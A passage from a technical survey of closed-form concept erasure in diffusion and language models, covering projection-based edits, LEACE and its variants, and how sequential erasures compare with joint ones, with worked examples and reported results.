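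OCE solves for several targets jointly but approximately. Unlike exact additive edits, a rotation can't move any output by more than twice its length, however similar the targets are, which rules out the fourteenfold updates seen earlier. Separately computed rotations can't be added, though, because the sum of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. An editor can multiply them, but the result usually depends on the order.

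### Finding the directions while the model draws

Projection edits remove a component instead of rotating it. *CURE* (2025) uses the text embeddings of prompts that name the target to find which directions to remove. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* that such embeddings miss much of how a concept appears, because a prompt's embedding is fixed while the image changes at every denoising step. Their method, first called PURE and later CASE, takes its directions from the attention layer's outputs, called activations, which depend on the unfinished image as well as the prompt.

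For a celebrity, style or cartoon character, the editor writes six short prompts for the target and runs each from ten random starting points for ten steps. At every layer, PURE averages the activations over all locations in the image, which gives 600 vectors. A singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for 95% of their variance, and P_F is the projection onto those directions. Prompts for nine concepts to keep give a second projection, P_R, in the same way. The edit multiplies both the key and the value matrices from the left by

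E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

CURE multiplies the layer's weight matrix from the right because text embeddings are the layer's inputs, while PURE has to multiply it from the left because its directions lie in the output space.

E leaves every vector in the retained subspace unchanged. Among all matrices that do so, it is the closest to I − P_F, which would remove the target directions completely. However, E can leave part of the target behind. If the target and retained subspaces are single directions with cosine p between them, E shrinks the target's vector to p² of its length, so 36% of the length remains at a cosine of 0.6 and 81% at 0.9. Double Projections removes all of the target in this case but requires a larger update.

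What remains in this example still points in the target's direction, so the edit would hardly work if length mattered as little as Sun and colleagues claim. This is only a rough test of their claim, because real subspaces have many directions.

The exact retention also applies only to value vectors in the estimated subspace. An activation is a weighted average of value vectors, so P_F and P_R describe the value space. Keys have the same number of entries but separate coordinates. Applying the same rotation to all queries and keys would leave every image unchanged but change what E removes from the keys. Moon and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't guarantee retention for the key matrices or justify applying the same E to them.

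To test whether activations cover more phrasings than text embeddings, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) builds one set of directions from each, using the same six prompts, and trains a simple classifier on each set to recognise the target concept. On longer, unseen prompts for the concept, the activation version had about five times the recall, the share of target prompts it recognised. High recall alone could come from a classifier that flags too many prompts, and it's unclear how many of these prompts leave out the concept's name. The project page presents PURE as an answer to prompts that evoke a concept without naming it, but the target prompts in its examples, such as one about Pikachu running up a mountain, do name it.

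The generated images give better evidence. Moon and colleagues erased three celebrities and three painters, one at a time. The table shows how often a detector recognised the target and the nine related concepts, averaged over these erasures.

| | Erased celebrity | Other celebrities | Erased style | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 68.5% | 62.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| UCE | 0.2% | 47.4% | 37.2% | 14.0% |
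| CURE | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.7% | 58.7% |
| PURE | 10.2% | 60.7% | 20.7% | 60.1% |

CURE and PURE use nearly the same projection, so most of the gap between them probably comes from using activations. UCE erased the celebrities more completely but did more damage to images of other people. When Moon and colleagues erased nudity, they used no retained prompts, and a score for preserving nearby concepts fell from 0.609 to 0.402. This fits the formula, because without retained prompts there is no P_R, and the edit removes everything the target images have in common, including ordinary content.

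Several targets can share one P_F if the editor pools their activations before the decomposition. Adding separately computed corrections instead would subtract shared directions twice. Retention stays exact on the estimated subspace for any number of targets, but erasure remains approximate. Moon and colleagues report a favourable balance between erasure and retention when erasing up to 100 styles together.

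PARSE, the method in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), also projects target directions out of the value space while preserving a bank of retained concepts. To handle unforeseen prompts, it then looks for learned embeddings that bring the erased concept back and uses them to expand the erased subspace.

### Merging the target with its anchor

*HOSE* stays closer to redirecting. It asks for

(W0 + D)(C − A) = 0

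so a target and its anchor must get the same output, but that output doesn't have to be the anchor's old one. As in SPEED, D can act only on directions that the retained concepts use little. HOSE varies the cutoff by layer, on the grounds that early layers handle textures and edges while deeper ones handle meaning. For harmful content, the cutoff is 5% of the largest eigenvalue of C0C0ᵀ in the early layers and 20% in most of the deeper ones. Eigenvalues measure squared use, so a direction in the deeper layers counts as free even if the retained concepts use it up to 45% as strongly as their main direction. Retention is therefore approximate.

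Varying the cutoff by layer seems to help slightly. A detector counted 560 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 178 with the strict cutoff in every layer, and 54 with the loose one. Varying it by layer gave 116, halfway between the last two counts, and an FID of 34.87, about one point better than the midpoint of their FIDs. The paper's other ablations are less informative because they compare different methods instead of isolating a component. The results listed for HOSE without either component are identical to UCE's, and those without layer-specific cutoffs are identical to SPEED's.

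With several targets, the erasure equation has an exact solution if the differences between targets and anchors stay independent after the projection. According to the HOSE paper, unrelated concepts should overlap little because text embeddings have many dimensions. Its experiments removed nudity and violence together but didn't compare this with removing each alone, so interference between HOSE's edits remains untested.

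### Changing the direction that gets removed

CARE, the method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, changes value vectors during generation and leaves the weights unchanged. It builds on AdaVD, a 2025 method that records the target concept's value vector t and subtracts the component along t from each value in a prompt. A gate applies the subtraction only to values similar enough to t. But t also contains features shared with other concepts, such as the general look of a face.

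CARE keeps the gate but subtracts along a different direction. With the values of M retained concepts as the rows of a matrix B, it uses

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

The matrix in brackets is large along directions where the retained values have large components, so its inverse shrinks those parts of t. When γ is large, d points in nearly the same direction as in AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t perpendicular to all the retained values, and in that limit the edit leaves their whole span unchanged. The example below uses a fully open gate and one retained value. That value and t both have length one, and the cosine between them is 0.6.

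| Direction removed | Length left of the target's value | Shift of the retained value |
|---|---|---|
| t itself (AdaVD) | 0% | 60% |
| CARE, γ = 0.5 | 39% | 24% |
| CARE, γ = 0.2 | 50% | 12% |
| Perpendicular part only | 60% | 0% |

In the last row, only the part of the target shared with the retained concept remains. This is deliberate, because that part could be the generic face.

In the paper's tests, raising γ strengthened erasure abruptly rather than gradually, although the paper calls γ a dial between erasure and preservation. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score was 30.01 at γ = 0.1, close to the unedited model, and 17.19 at γ = 0.2. Raising γ further made erasure slightly worse, with scores of 17.65 at γ = 1 and 18.95 for AdaVD, whereas the formula predicts that erasure should improve. Using people related to Lee as the retained concepts, instead of a disjoint group, raised his CLIP score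 to 22.88, as expected, but also raised the FID for Tom Cruise from 6.53 to 9.98, which the theory doesn't explain.

The preservation results are also puzzling. When CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, but his FID was only 7.42, which would mean his images had barely changed. When CARE erased Mickey Mouse as well, SpongeBob's CLIP score was back at 27.24. Such a large drop and recovery makes it hard to rely on either measure in that run.

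For several targets, CARE computes a direction for each and adds up the removals. This is exact only if the directions are orthogonal and the gates are fully open. If the directions aren't orthogonal, the removals interfere in the same way as summed single edits. Making the directions orthogonal first fixes this interference, but each gate still responds to one original target, so a partly closed gate for the first target can leave behind a component that the second target shares with it.

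In the joint tests, CARE lowered Mickey Mouse's CLIP score only to 22.55, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.93. This may be because Mickey is harder for CARE to erase, rather than because the edits interfere with each other. Adding SpongeBob as a third target changed the scores for Snoopy and Mickey by at most 0.01, and Snoopy's score was almost the same when Snoopy was erased alone. However, the paper has no run that erases Mickey alone.

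## How does closed-form erasure from internal representations work?

The edits so far all start from text or images of the target, but some concepts offer no such starting point. For example, a classifier can often predict a person's gender from a language model's activations as it processes a short biography, but no single vector represents gender in every biography. Researchers describe a concept like this with labels instead. They run many texts through the network, record the activation vector x for each one at some layer, and attach a label z, say 1 for women and 0 for men. The aim is to change the activations so that a classifier can no longer predict z from them. The edit only has to remove information, so it needs no anchor like "a person", which replaced Clinton in the earlier edit.

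### When no linear classifier can read the label

A linear classifier guesses a label from the score wᵀx + b, where x is the vector of activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines activations as linearly guarding a label if, for every convex loss (such as squared error or logistic loss), no linear classifier has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. It proves that this holds exactly when every entry of x has zero covariance with the label.

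For a yes-or-no label, let p be the share of ones, and μ1 and μ0 the average activations of the two groups. The covariance is then the vector

s = p(1 − p)(μ1 − μ0)

so zero covariance means that both groups have the same average activation. Equal averages are enough to defeat the classifier. Under a convex loss, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. If the groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and a constant guess equal to that score does at least as well.

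Equal averages are also necessary. At the best constant guess under the logistic loss, where w = 0, the slope of the average loss with respect to w is −s. If s isn't zero, a small step of w along s lowers the loss, so the classifier can do better than the best constant guess.

The restriction to convex losses matters a little. Suppose x is a single number, with values −1, −1 and 2 for three men and 0, 0 and 0 for three women. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from x. But classifying everyone with a value above −0.5 as a woman gives the right answer for five of the six people.

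### Deriving LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) guards the label by applying an affine map x′ = Px + b to the activations x. If s is the covariance of x with the label, then the covariance of x′ with the label is Ps, and guarding the label requires Ps = 0. Many matrices P satisfy this, and LEACE picks the one that gives the smallest mean squared change in the activations.

This is easiest to find after whitening, which rescales the data so that its entries have variance one and no correlation with each other. If μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix of x, the whitened activation is

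y = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

and its covariance with the label is u = Σ^(−1/2)s. (If Σ has no inverse, the pseudoinverse takes its place.) For whitened data, the mean square of any linear function gᵀy is simply the squared length of g. Each entry of x − μ is a function of this kind, with g a row of Σ^(1/2). The function gᵀy is uncorrelated with the label if g is perpendicular to u, so the closest permissible function comes from removing the component of g along u. Doing this for every entry and returning to the original coordinates gives

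x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

where Π projects onto u. In words, LEACE whitens, finds the component along the label's covariance, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. For a single yes-or-no label the formula reduces to

x′ = x − s · sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The number sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the least-squares linear regression's prediction of the label from x, minus the label's average. LEACE shifts the activation along the difference between the group averages, in proportion to this number.

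The same eraser is optimal however the errors are weighted, because the argument applies to each entry separately and holds in any coordinate system. It therefore changes both x and the next layer's output as little as possible.

Belrose and colleagues give a small example. The first coordinate x1 and the label z are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the second coordinate is x2 = x1 + z. Only x2 has any covariance with the label. Setting x2 to zero removes this covariance, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE also removes it, but by replacing x2 with x1, which reduces the mean squared change to 1 because x1 partly predicts x2.

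### Folding the eraser into the weights

Suppose the next layer computes W0x + c. Feeding it x′ instead gives W0Px + (W0b + c), so an editor can replace the weights with W0P and the bias with W0b + c and leave the rest of the network alone. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, point out that such maps then add nothing to the running cost. In the notation of the earlier sections, the weight change for one label is

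D = −W0s sᵀΣ⁻¹ / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

and the bias changes by −Dμ. This is the exact edit that Gupta and colleagues derived for language models, with s as the target embedding, −W0s as its required change, and Σ in place of K0. The two lines of work thus arrive at the same formula. The practical difference is in what they protect. UCE preserves a list of named concepts, while LEACE limits the average change over whatever texts the editor collected.

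Folding the eraser into the next layer hides the label only from that layer. In a transformer, several matrices use the same activation, and part of it bypasses them unchanged, so the editor has to fold the eraser into every matrix that uses it. Alternatively, the editor can multiply the matrix that produces the activation by P from the left and adjust its bias.

Gaintseva and colleagues also connect LEACE to steering, which controls a model by adding or removing a direction in its activations during generation. Steering usually removes a behaviour by subtracting the activation's component along the difference between the two group averages. They prove that this is equivalent to LEACE when the data is already white. On other data, it still removes all linear information about the label, but changes the activations more than necessary. Doubling LEACE's correction flips the sign of the covariance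 between the activations and the concept instead of removing it, which swaps the concept with its opposite.

### Erasing several labels

To erase several labels at once, we make the covariance s a matrix with one column per label, and Π projects onto the span of all the whitened columns. The edits can't conflict, even when the labels are related, because the required changes are −W0 times the targets, so any linear dependence among the targets also holds among the changes.

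Joint erasure guards each label but not every combination of labels. For example, a coordinate might be high for female surgeons and male nurses and low for male surgeons and female nurses. If the four groups are equally common, this coordinate has zero covariance with both gender and profession, so a joint eraser leaves it unchanged. A linear classifier can still use it to help identify female surgeons. To prevent this, the editor has to add the combination as a separate label.

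Refitting the second eraser to the output of the first gives the same result as the joint eraser, whichever label is erased first. Let u1 and u2 be the covariances of the two labels with the whitened representation y. The first eraser removes the component of y along u1. The remaining data still has unit variance and no correlations in the directions orthogonal to u1, so it needs no further whitening. Its covariance with the second label is u2 minus the projection of u2 onto u1, and the second eraser removes the component along this vector. Together, the two erasers remove the span of u1 and u2, as the joint eraser does. The result also holds in the original coordinates because LEACE's solution is optimal in every coordinate system.

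Fitting both erasers to the original data and then applying them in turn can fail. Let u1 and u2 have length one and a cosine of 0.6. The first eraser changes the second label's covariance from u2 to u2 − 0.6u1. The second eraser removes the component along u2, the direction it learned from the original data, and leaves

−0.6(u1 − 0.6u2)

which has length 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. So 48% of the second label's covariance survives, although its eraser came last, while the first label stays fully erased. Subtracting both corrections at once, each computed from the original activations, is worse.

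| Method | First label's covariance left | Second label's covariance left |
|---|---|---|
| Joint eraser | 0% | 0% |
| Second eraser refitted after the first | 0% | 0% |
| Both fitted to the original data, applied in turn | 0% | 48% |
| Both fitted to the original data, corrections added up | 60% | 60% |

If the cosine is p, the leak in the third row is p√(1 − p²). This is never more than 50%, and it is small when the labels are nearly unrelated or nearly identical. Applying the same pair of erasers again multiplies the leak by p², so a second pass would reduce a 48% leak to 17%.

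Removing one label also makes related ones harder to recover. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures this interference as the share of one concept's recoverability that is lost when LEACE erases another. If recoverability is the variance that a linear regression explains, the interference between two single labels in the whitened picture is p², or 36% in the example. Pont and Garth also trained a transformation to separate the unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasers. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 21.89 points, with comparable leakage. Their method requires iterative optimisation, which LEACE avoids.

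As with MEMIT, each edit changes what later layers receive, so the same fitting problem arises between layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the first layer's eraser, apply it, pass the edited activations to the next layer and fit that layer's eraser, continuing through the network. They call this concept scrubbing. They used it to remove part-of-speech information from seven language models, then measured how many bits each model needed to predict a byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the figure rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, which erases using an orthogonal projection without whitening. Erasing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

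Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on part-of-speech information and that LEACE does less collateral damage than SAL. But three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Pythia 12B needed 3.20 bits, compared with the baseline's 2.66. Minimal changes at every layer can still add up to severe damage, so it is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from removing the concept. LEACE also made the activations at some layers grow until the computation failed, because an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's just enough to stop the growth. The mixture still guards the label, because Ps = 0 for both matrices.

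### Iterative methods

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the direction of its weights from the activations, and repeats until no new classifier does better than chance. One round is usually not enough. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) identifies a reason in the case of linear regression. The best regressor's weights point along Σ⁻¹s, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and s is their covariance with the label, but the direction to remove is s. The two directions are the same when the data is white, so one round would then be enough.

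In the two-coordinate example, the regressor predicts z as x2 − x1, so INLP first projects out (−1, 1), which is the wrong direction.

| Method | What remains of (x1, x2) | Mean squared change | Label variance a regression still explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set x2 to zero | (x1, 0) | 2 | 0% |
| LEACE | (x1, x1) | 1 | 0% |
| INLP, one round | both coordinates equal (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 0% |

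INLP guards the label here only by deleting everything.

Ravfogel and colleagues' alternative, RLACE, is a game between two players. One player chooses a projection that removes k directions, and the other trains a classifier on the projected data. The first player tries to make the classifier's loss as high as possible. Ravfogel and colleagues found a formula for the linear regression version, which removes s, but found no formula for classification. Because the set of projection matrices is hard to search, they widened it to include all mixtures of projections and alternated gradient steps for the two players. A theorem that Belrose and colleagues published a year later implies that the regression formula also solves the classification game. On centred data, a classifier can do no better than a constant guess once s is removed, and no projection can raise its loss further.

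Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), had already found that removing the difference between the group averages guarded gender against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and let words keep more of their original neighbours. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations, so the extra rounds may remove something that linear guardedness doesn't measure. The better score could equally be a side effect of INLP removing so much other information.

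Belrose and colleagues compared how well the methods erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, using one summary vector per biography from the language model's last layer. INLP and RLACE removed between 1 and 100 directions, while LEACE removed one. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP didn't. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, since it needs only averages, covariances and one matrix decomposition.

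For parts of speech, the two methods differ more in how many dimensions they remove. With 18 tags, each round of INLP removes up to 18 directions, so 20 rounds cut the rank of BERT's activations by 360, nearly half of the 768 dimensions. A classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 directions, one fewer than the number of tags because the labels for each word always add up to one. The methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses parts of speech. When they were applied to one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, which would suggest that BERT uses parts of speech there, while LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

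### Keeping the covariance with a task

LEACE makes the smallest change on average but doesn't know which information anyone needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take the example of a classifier that screens job applications by profession. Professions correlate with gender, so erasing gender also removes some of what distinguishes a nurse from a surgeon. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version), adds a second condition. If t is the covariance of x with the task label, the map must satisfy

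Ps = 0 and Pt = t

and among the maps that do, SPLINCE picks the one with the smallest mean squared change. This is a null-space constraint again, with the gender covariance as the target and the task covariance as the retained concept. Let u and v be the two covariances after whitening, scaled to length one, with cosine p. The solution in whitened coordinates is

y′ = y − u(u − pv)ᵀy / (1 − p²)

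LEACE would shrink the task's covariance to √(1 − p²) of its length, which is 80% when the cosine p is 0.6 and 44% when it is 0.9. SPLINCE keeps the full covariance, but its typical change is 1/√(1 − p²) times as large as LEACE's. Exact retention increased the change in Double Projections by the same factor.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that, despite SPLINCE's extra condition, SPLINCE and LEACE lead to identical predictions if someone retrains a linear classifier on the edited activations without regularisation. This is because both delete the same direction and an invertible map connects what remains. The choice between them matters when training penalises large weights or when the later layers stay frozen, as they normally do when an eraser is folded into a network's weights.

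### What a guarded representation still reveals

Linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. If women's activations have the same average as men's but are more spread out, a classifier that measures distance from the average can tell many of the women's activations from the men's. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure used kernels, which are fixed families of nonlinear functions, but an eraser fitted to one kernel did not work well against others.

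A second gap, also for linear classifiers, is that guardedness equalises the average scores of all women and all men, but not necessarily those of women and men within the same profession. In the biographies experiment, erasure reduced a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the difference in how often it correctly classified women and men in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084. After the classifier was retrained on the erased activations, its accuracy was 78.1%, but the difference rose again to 0.158.

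*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two kinds of equality conflict. Its main example is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the paper's data, 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for the tube group and 0.11 for the others, but guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. A score that ignores the disease can meet this requirement. If the score stays informative about the disease, its average must differ between patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in whether they have a tube, and this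 difference reveals the tube. SPLINCE can't avoid the conflict, because it preserves the covariance with the diagnosis, which guarantees that the score stays informative.

He and colleagues tested this on CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with embeddings mainly from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They split the patients into five groups for cross-validation, fitted the eraser on one set of patients, trained attackers on another and tested on a third. The attackers were logistic regression and a small neural network, and they used validation data to choose the better one. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For the "same diagnosis" rows, the attacker is also given the diagnosis, and the score compares only images with the same diagnosis.

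| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scored 0.771 on the LEACE embeddings. Two common checks would have missed this. A linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. The attack on all images scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, so the embeddings seemed to add nothing.

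Most of that leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to prevent. A smaller part comes from the conflict that He and colleagues proved. To isolate this part, they fitted the eraser to the released embeddings themselves, which removes the estimation error. Logistic regression then scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses.

Their own variant, TC-LEACE, erases the covariance with tubes within each diagnosis but leaves the overall covariance in place. It is the joint eraser for two labels, tubes among patients with a pneumothorax and tubes among the rest. In the test that removed estimation error, it brought logistic regression down to 0.502 and 0.483. In the main test, it leaked about as much within a diagnosis as LEACE but did less harm to the task, with the linear pneumothorax classifier losing 0.042 instead of 0.176. Only 34 images in each test fold show a tube without a pneumothorax,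 and fitting the eraser meant estimating a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such cases, so the figures for that group are uncertain.

The study also tested a method that uses each image's true label to subtract its group's average difference. Belrose and colleagues derive the same formula, which they call Oracle LEACE, as the smallest possible edit when labels are available. On the X-rays, the method made the result worse, raising the neural network's score within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 above the unedited embeddings, depending on the encoder. Most of the average difference between the tube groups comes from the disease, so subtracting it from patients who share a diagnosis creates a new difference between them.

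He and colleagues tested whether the pattern is general using CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces, with four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within groups, keeping 91.5% to 97.3% of their original advantage over chance. On all images, a linear attacker scored only 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, while a neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between groups. It had little effect on the rest, and the average reduction over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

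## Does it matter whether concepts are erased together or one after another?

Removal requests rarely arrive at the same time. A provider that erased Bill Clinton in March may have to erase Tom Cruise in June from weights it has already edited. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that most erasure methods for image generators assume all requests arrive at once, and that models lose their general usefulness when requests come in sequence.

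A provider that has kept the original weights and the list of targets can start again from those weights each time a target is added, and solve jointly for all the targets so far. It can also get exactly the same result by updating its current weights, if it keeps one extra matrix.

### Reproducing the joint solve one request at a time

Number the targets in order of arrival. After j requests, UCE's joint solution is D_j = B_jN_j⁻¹, where

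B_j = r_1c_1ᵀ + … + r_jc_jᵀ and N_j = K0 + c_1c_1ᵀ + … + c_jc_jᵀ

A new request adds one term to each sum. Since B_(j−1) = D_(j−1)N_(j−1) and N_(j−1) = N_j − c_jc_jᵀ, the new solution is

D_j = [D_(j−1)(N_j − c_jc_jᵀ) + r_jc_jᵀ] N_j⁻¹ = D_(j−1) + (r_j − D_(j−1)c_j) c_jᵀN_j⁻¹

With W_(j−1) = W0 + D_(j−1) for the weights after the previous request, the round bracket equals W0a_j − W_(j−1)c_j, the output wanted for the new target minus the output it gets now. The last term is therefore the ordinary formula for one target, applied to the edited weights, and the result matches the joint solve after every request if two conditions hold:

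- After each erasure, the editor adds the erased embedding to the retention matrix, so that K becomes K + ccᵀ.
- The wanted output is W0a, computed from the original weights and not from the edited ones.

One matrix, K, is enough because the total squared error for all the earlier requests is a quadratic function of the weights. The current weights minimize this error, and K determines how steeply it rises as the weights move away in any direction. The next solution depends on the earlier requests only through the current weights and K.

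This is recursive least squares, which *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (2022) presents as a way to save computation and storage when data arrive in real time. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) applies the same one-step identity to language models that receive new facts over a long period. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves the equivalence for MEMIT.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, K is a 768 by 768 matrix and takes up about 2.4 megabytes. The editor uses the same K for every key and value matrix. In LLaMA-3-8B, a language model, the corresponding matrix takes up 0.8 gigabytes for each edited layer. The editor also needs W0, or at least the original outputs for the anchors.

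The equivalence holds only if the input vectors stay fixed, as they do in Stable Diffusion. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* warns that they may change when an editor modifies several layers of a language model.

Null-space methods have a recursive form too. If P projects onto the directions that the edit may use, the update becomes

D_j = D_(j−1) + (r_j − D_(j−1)c_j) c_jᵀP N_j⁻¹

where N_j is now the sum of the terms c_ic_iᵀP plus a multiple of the identity. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives this for AlphaEdit. It carries over to SPEED as long as P stays the same, because SPEED's equality constraints only narrow the space that P projects onto. But SPEED's filter chooses the retained list by looking at the targets, so a joint run and a sequence of single runs would normally use different projections.

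With a hard constraint and no penalty, as in Double Projections, each erased concept is added to the retained ones. The next edit can use only the part of its target that is perpendicular to the retained concepts and to all earlier targets. Each erasure therefore uses up one dimension, as in the joint problem.

#### Rounding errors

How the editor computes the update makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can on a computer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tested this by writing 10,000 facts into Qwen3-8B one at a time with 32-bit numbers. The joint solve succeeded on 91.3% of the facts, compared with 81.2% for a recursion that also updated the inverse of N step by step to save time. Inverting N from scratch at every step raised the recursion's success rate to 88.2%. Keeping the running sums B and N and computing the weights from W0 each time matched the joint solve at 91.3%.

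Erasure from Stable Diffusion involves far fewer steps and a much smaller matrix, so an editor can use the safest of the three options. That option requires storing a B for every edited matrix, and each B is as large as the matrix it belongs to.

A sequential method that matches the joint solve also has its faults. The success rate was 98.8% after the first 1,000 facts and later fell to 91.3%, so some of the decline comes from the number of edits rather than their order. In the test by Li and colleagues, UCE's joint solve for 100 celebrities did severe damage, and a recursion that matched it exactly would do the same damage.

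### What a fixed retained list leaves out

If the editor solves for each new target with the same K0, nothing protects the earlier erasures. Clinton and Cruise can again serve as the example, with embeddings of length one, a cosine of 0.6 between them and a uniform penalty of 0.1. The editor erases Clinton first. The anchors are at right angles to both men's embeddings, so the anchors' outputs don't change.

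| | Change for Clinton | Change for Cruise | Clinton's share if r2 = −r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or recursive | 0.87r1 + 0.07r2 | 0.07r1 + 0.87r2 | 80% |
| In sequence, fixed K0 | 0.61r1 + 0.55r2 | 0.05r1 + 0.91r2 | 7% |

After the first edit, Clinton had 91% of the required change. If Cruise needs the opposite change, the second edit undoes nearly all of it, and the provider would have no reason to recheck Clinton because the latest erasure worked. If both men need the same change, Clinton's overshoots to 116% of what was required. A shared anchor makes this milder case more likely.

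*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) observed such a return in small language models. After a cut removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, the model's error on that fact (negative log-likelihood) was 8.91, up from 0.05 before any editing. Two later cuts, aimed at unrelated concepts, lowered it to 5.21 and then 4.85. Most of the erasure survived, but the paper reasonably concludes that an editor has to retest old deletions after every new one unless the method guarantees their stability.

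Evidence on batch size is mixed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that MEMIT worked best with all requests in one batch and got sharply worse as the batches shrank. In a test on Llama-3-8b with batches of 20, facts from the first batch were reliable at first but became less so as later batches were added. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) tested batches of up to 4,096 facts on Llama-3 and found that very large batches degraded the model more, while a sequence of smaller ones gave better results. Both can be right, because solving for all the edits together minimizes only the squared error at one layer, and a model can get worse even as that error falls.

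#### How far the weights can drift

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives upper bounds on the size of the weights after t edits. The bound grows in proportion to t if each edit ignores the earlier ones. It grows with the logarithm of t if the editor adds earlier inputs to the retention matrix but applies each required change without subtracting what previous edits have already done. The bound is constant for the recursive solution.

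A single weight with a retention term of 1 attains these bounds when the same edit is repeated. After 100 repeats, the weight has moved by 50r, 4.2r and 0.99r respectively.

I don't think the linear bound explains much about erasure. A UCE edit computed on the current weights reduces only the remaining difference between the concept's output and the anchor's, so repeating the same erasure 100 times would move the output closer and closer to the anchor's until it stopped changing. The constant bound is limited too, because its proof assumes that the edited inputs cover every direction of the space, which takes at least 768 erasures in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

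A moving anchor can do more harm. If an edit for Clinton also shifts the output for "a person", and the editor uses the edited weights to compute the next desired output, then the next edit moves its target toward the shifted output. Suppose all targets start with the same output, each edit moves the anchor away from that output by 5% of the change required for the target, and no edit affects later targets. The distance from target to anchor then grows by 5% with each edit, reaching about 130 times its original size after 100 edits. In practice, the edits would also move later targets, which could slow or reverse this growth. But compounding errors could turn a portrait into noise much faster than errors of a fixed size would.

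### The error that builds up in a sequence

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* analyses a sequence in which the retained list stays fixed and each step solves for one target on the current weights. Each update then has rank one, so it is the product of an output direction α_i and an input direction β_i:

D_i = α_iβ_iᵀ

For an input x, edit i adds (β_iᵀx)α_i, where the number β_iᵀx is the edit's activation.

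The paper defines the accumulated error on x as the squared length of the total change minus the squared length of the one change intended for x, if there is one. For an everyday prompt that no edit was aimed at, the intended change is zero. Multiplying out the square gives a sum over pairs of edits,

Σ (β_iᵀx)(α_iᵀα_j)(β_jᵀx)

without the term in which both i and j are the intended edit.

The next step splits x into a multiple of the shared anchor a and a remainder perpendicular to it, x = sa + x⊥. Each activation becomes s(β_iᵀa) + β_iᵀx⊥, and the error separates into three parts:

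| Part | Terms in the sum |
|---|---|
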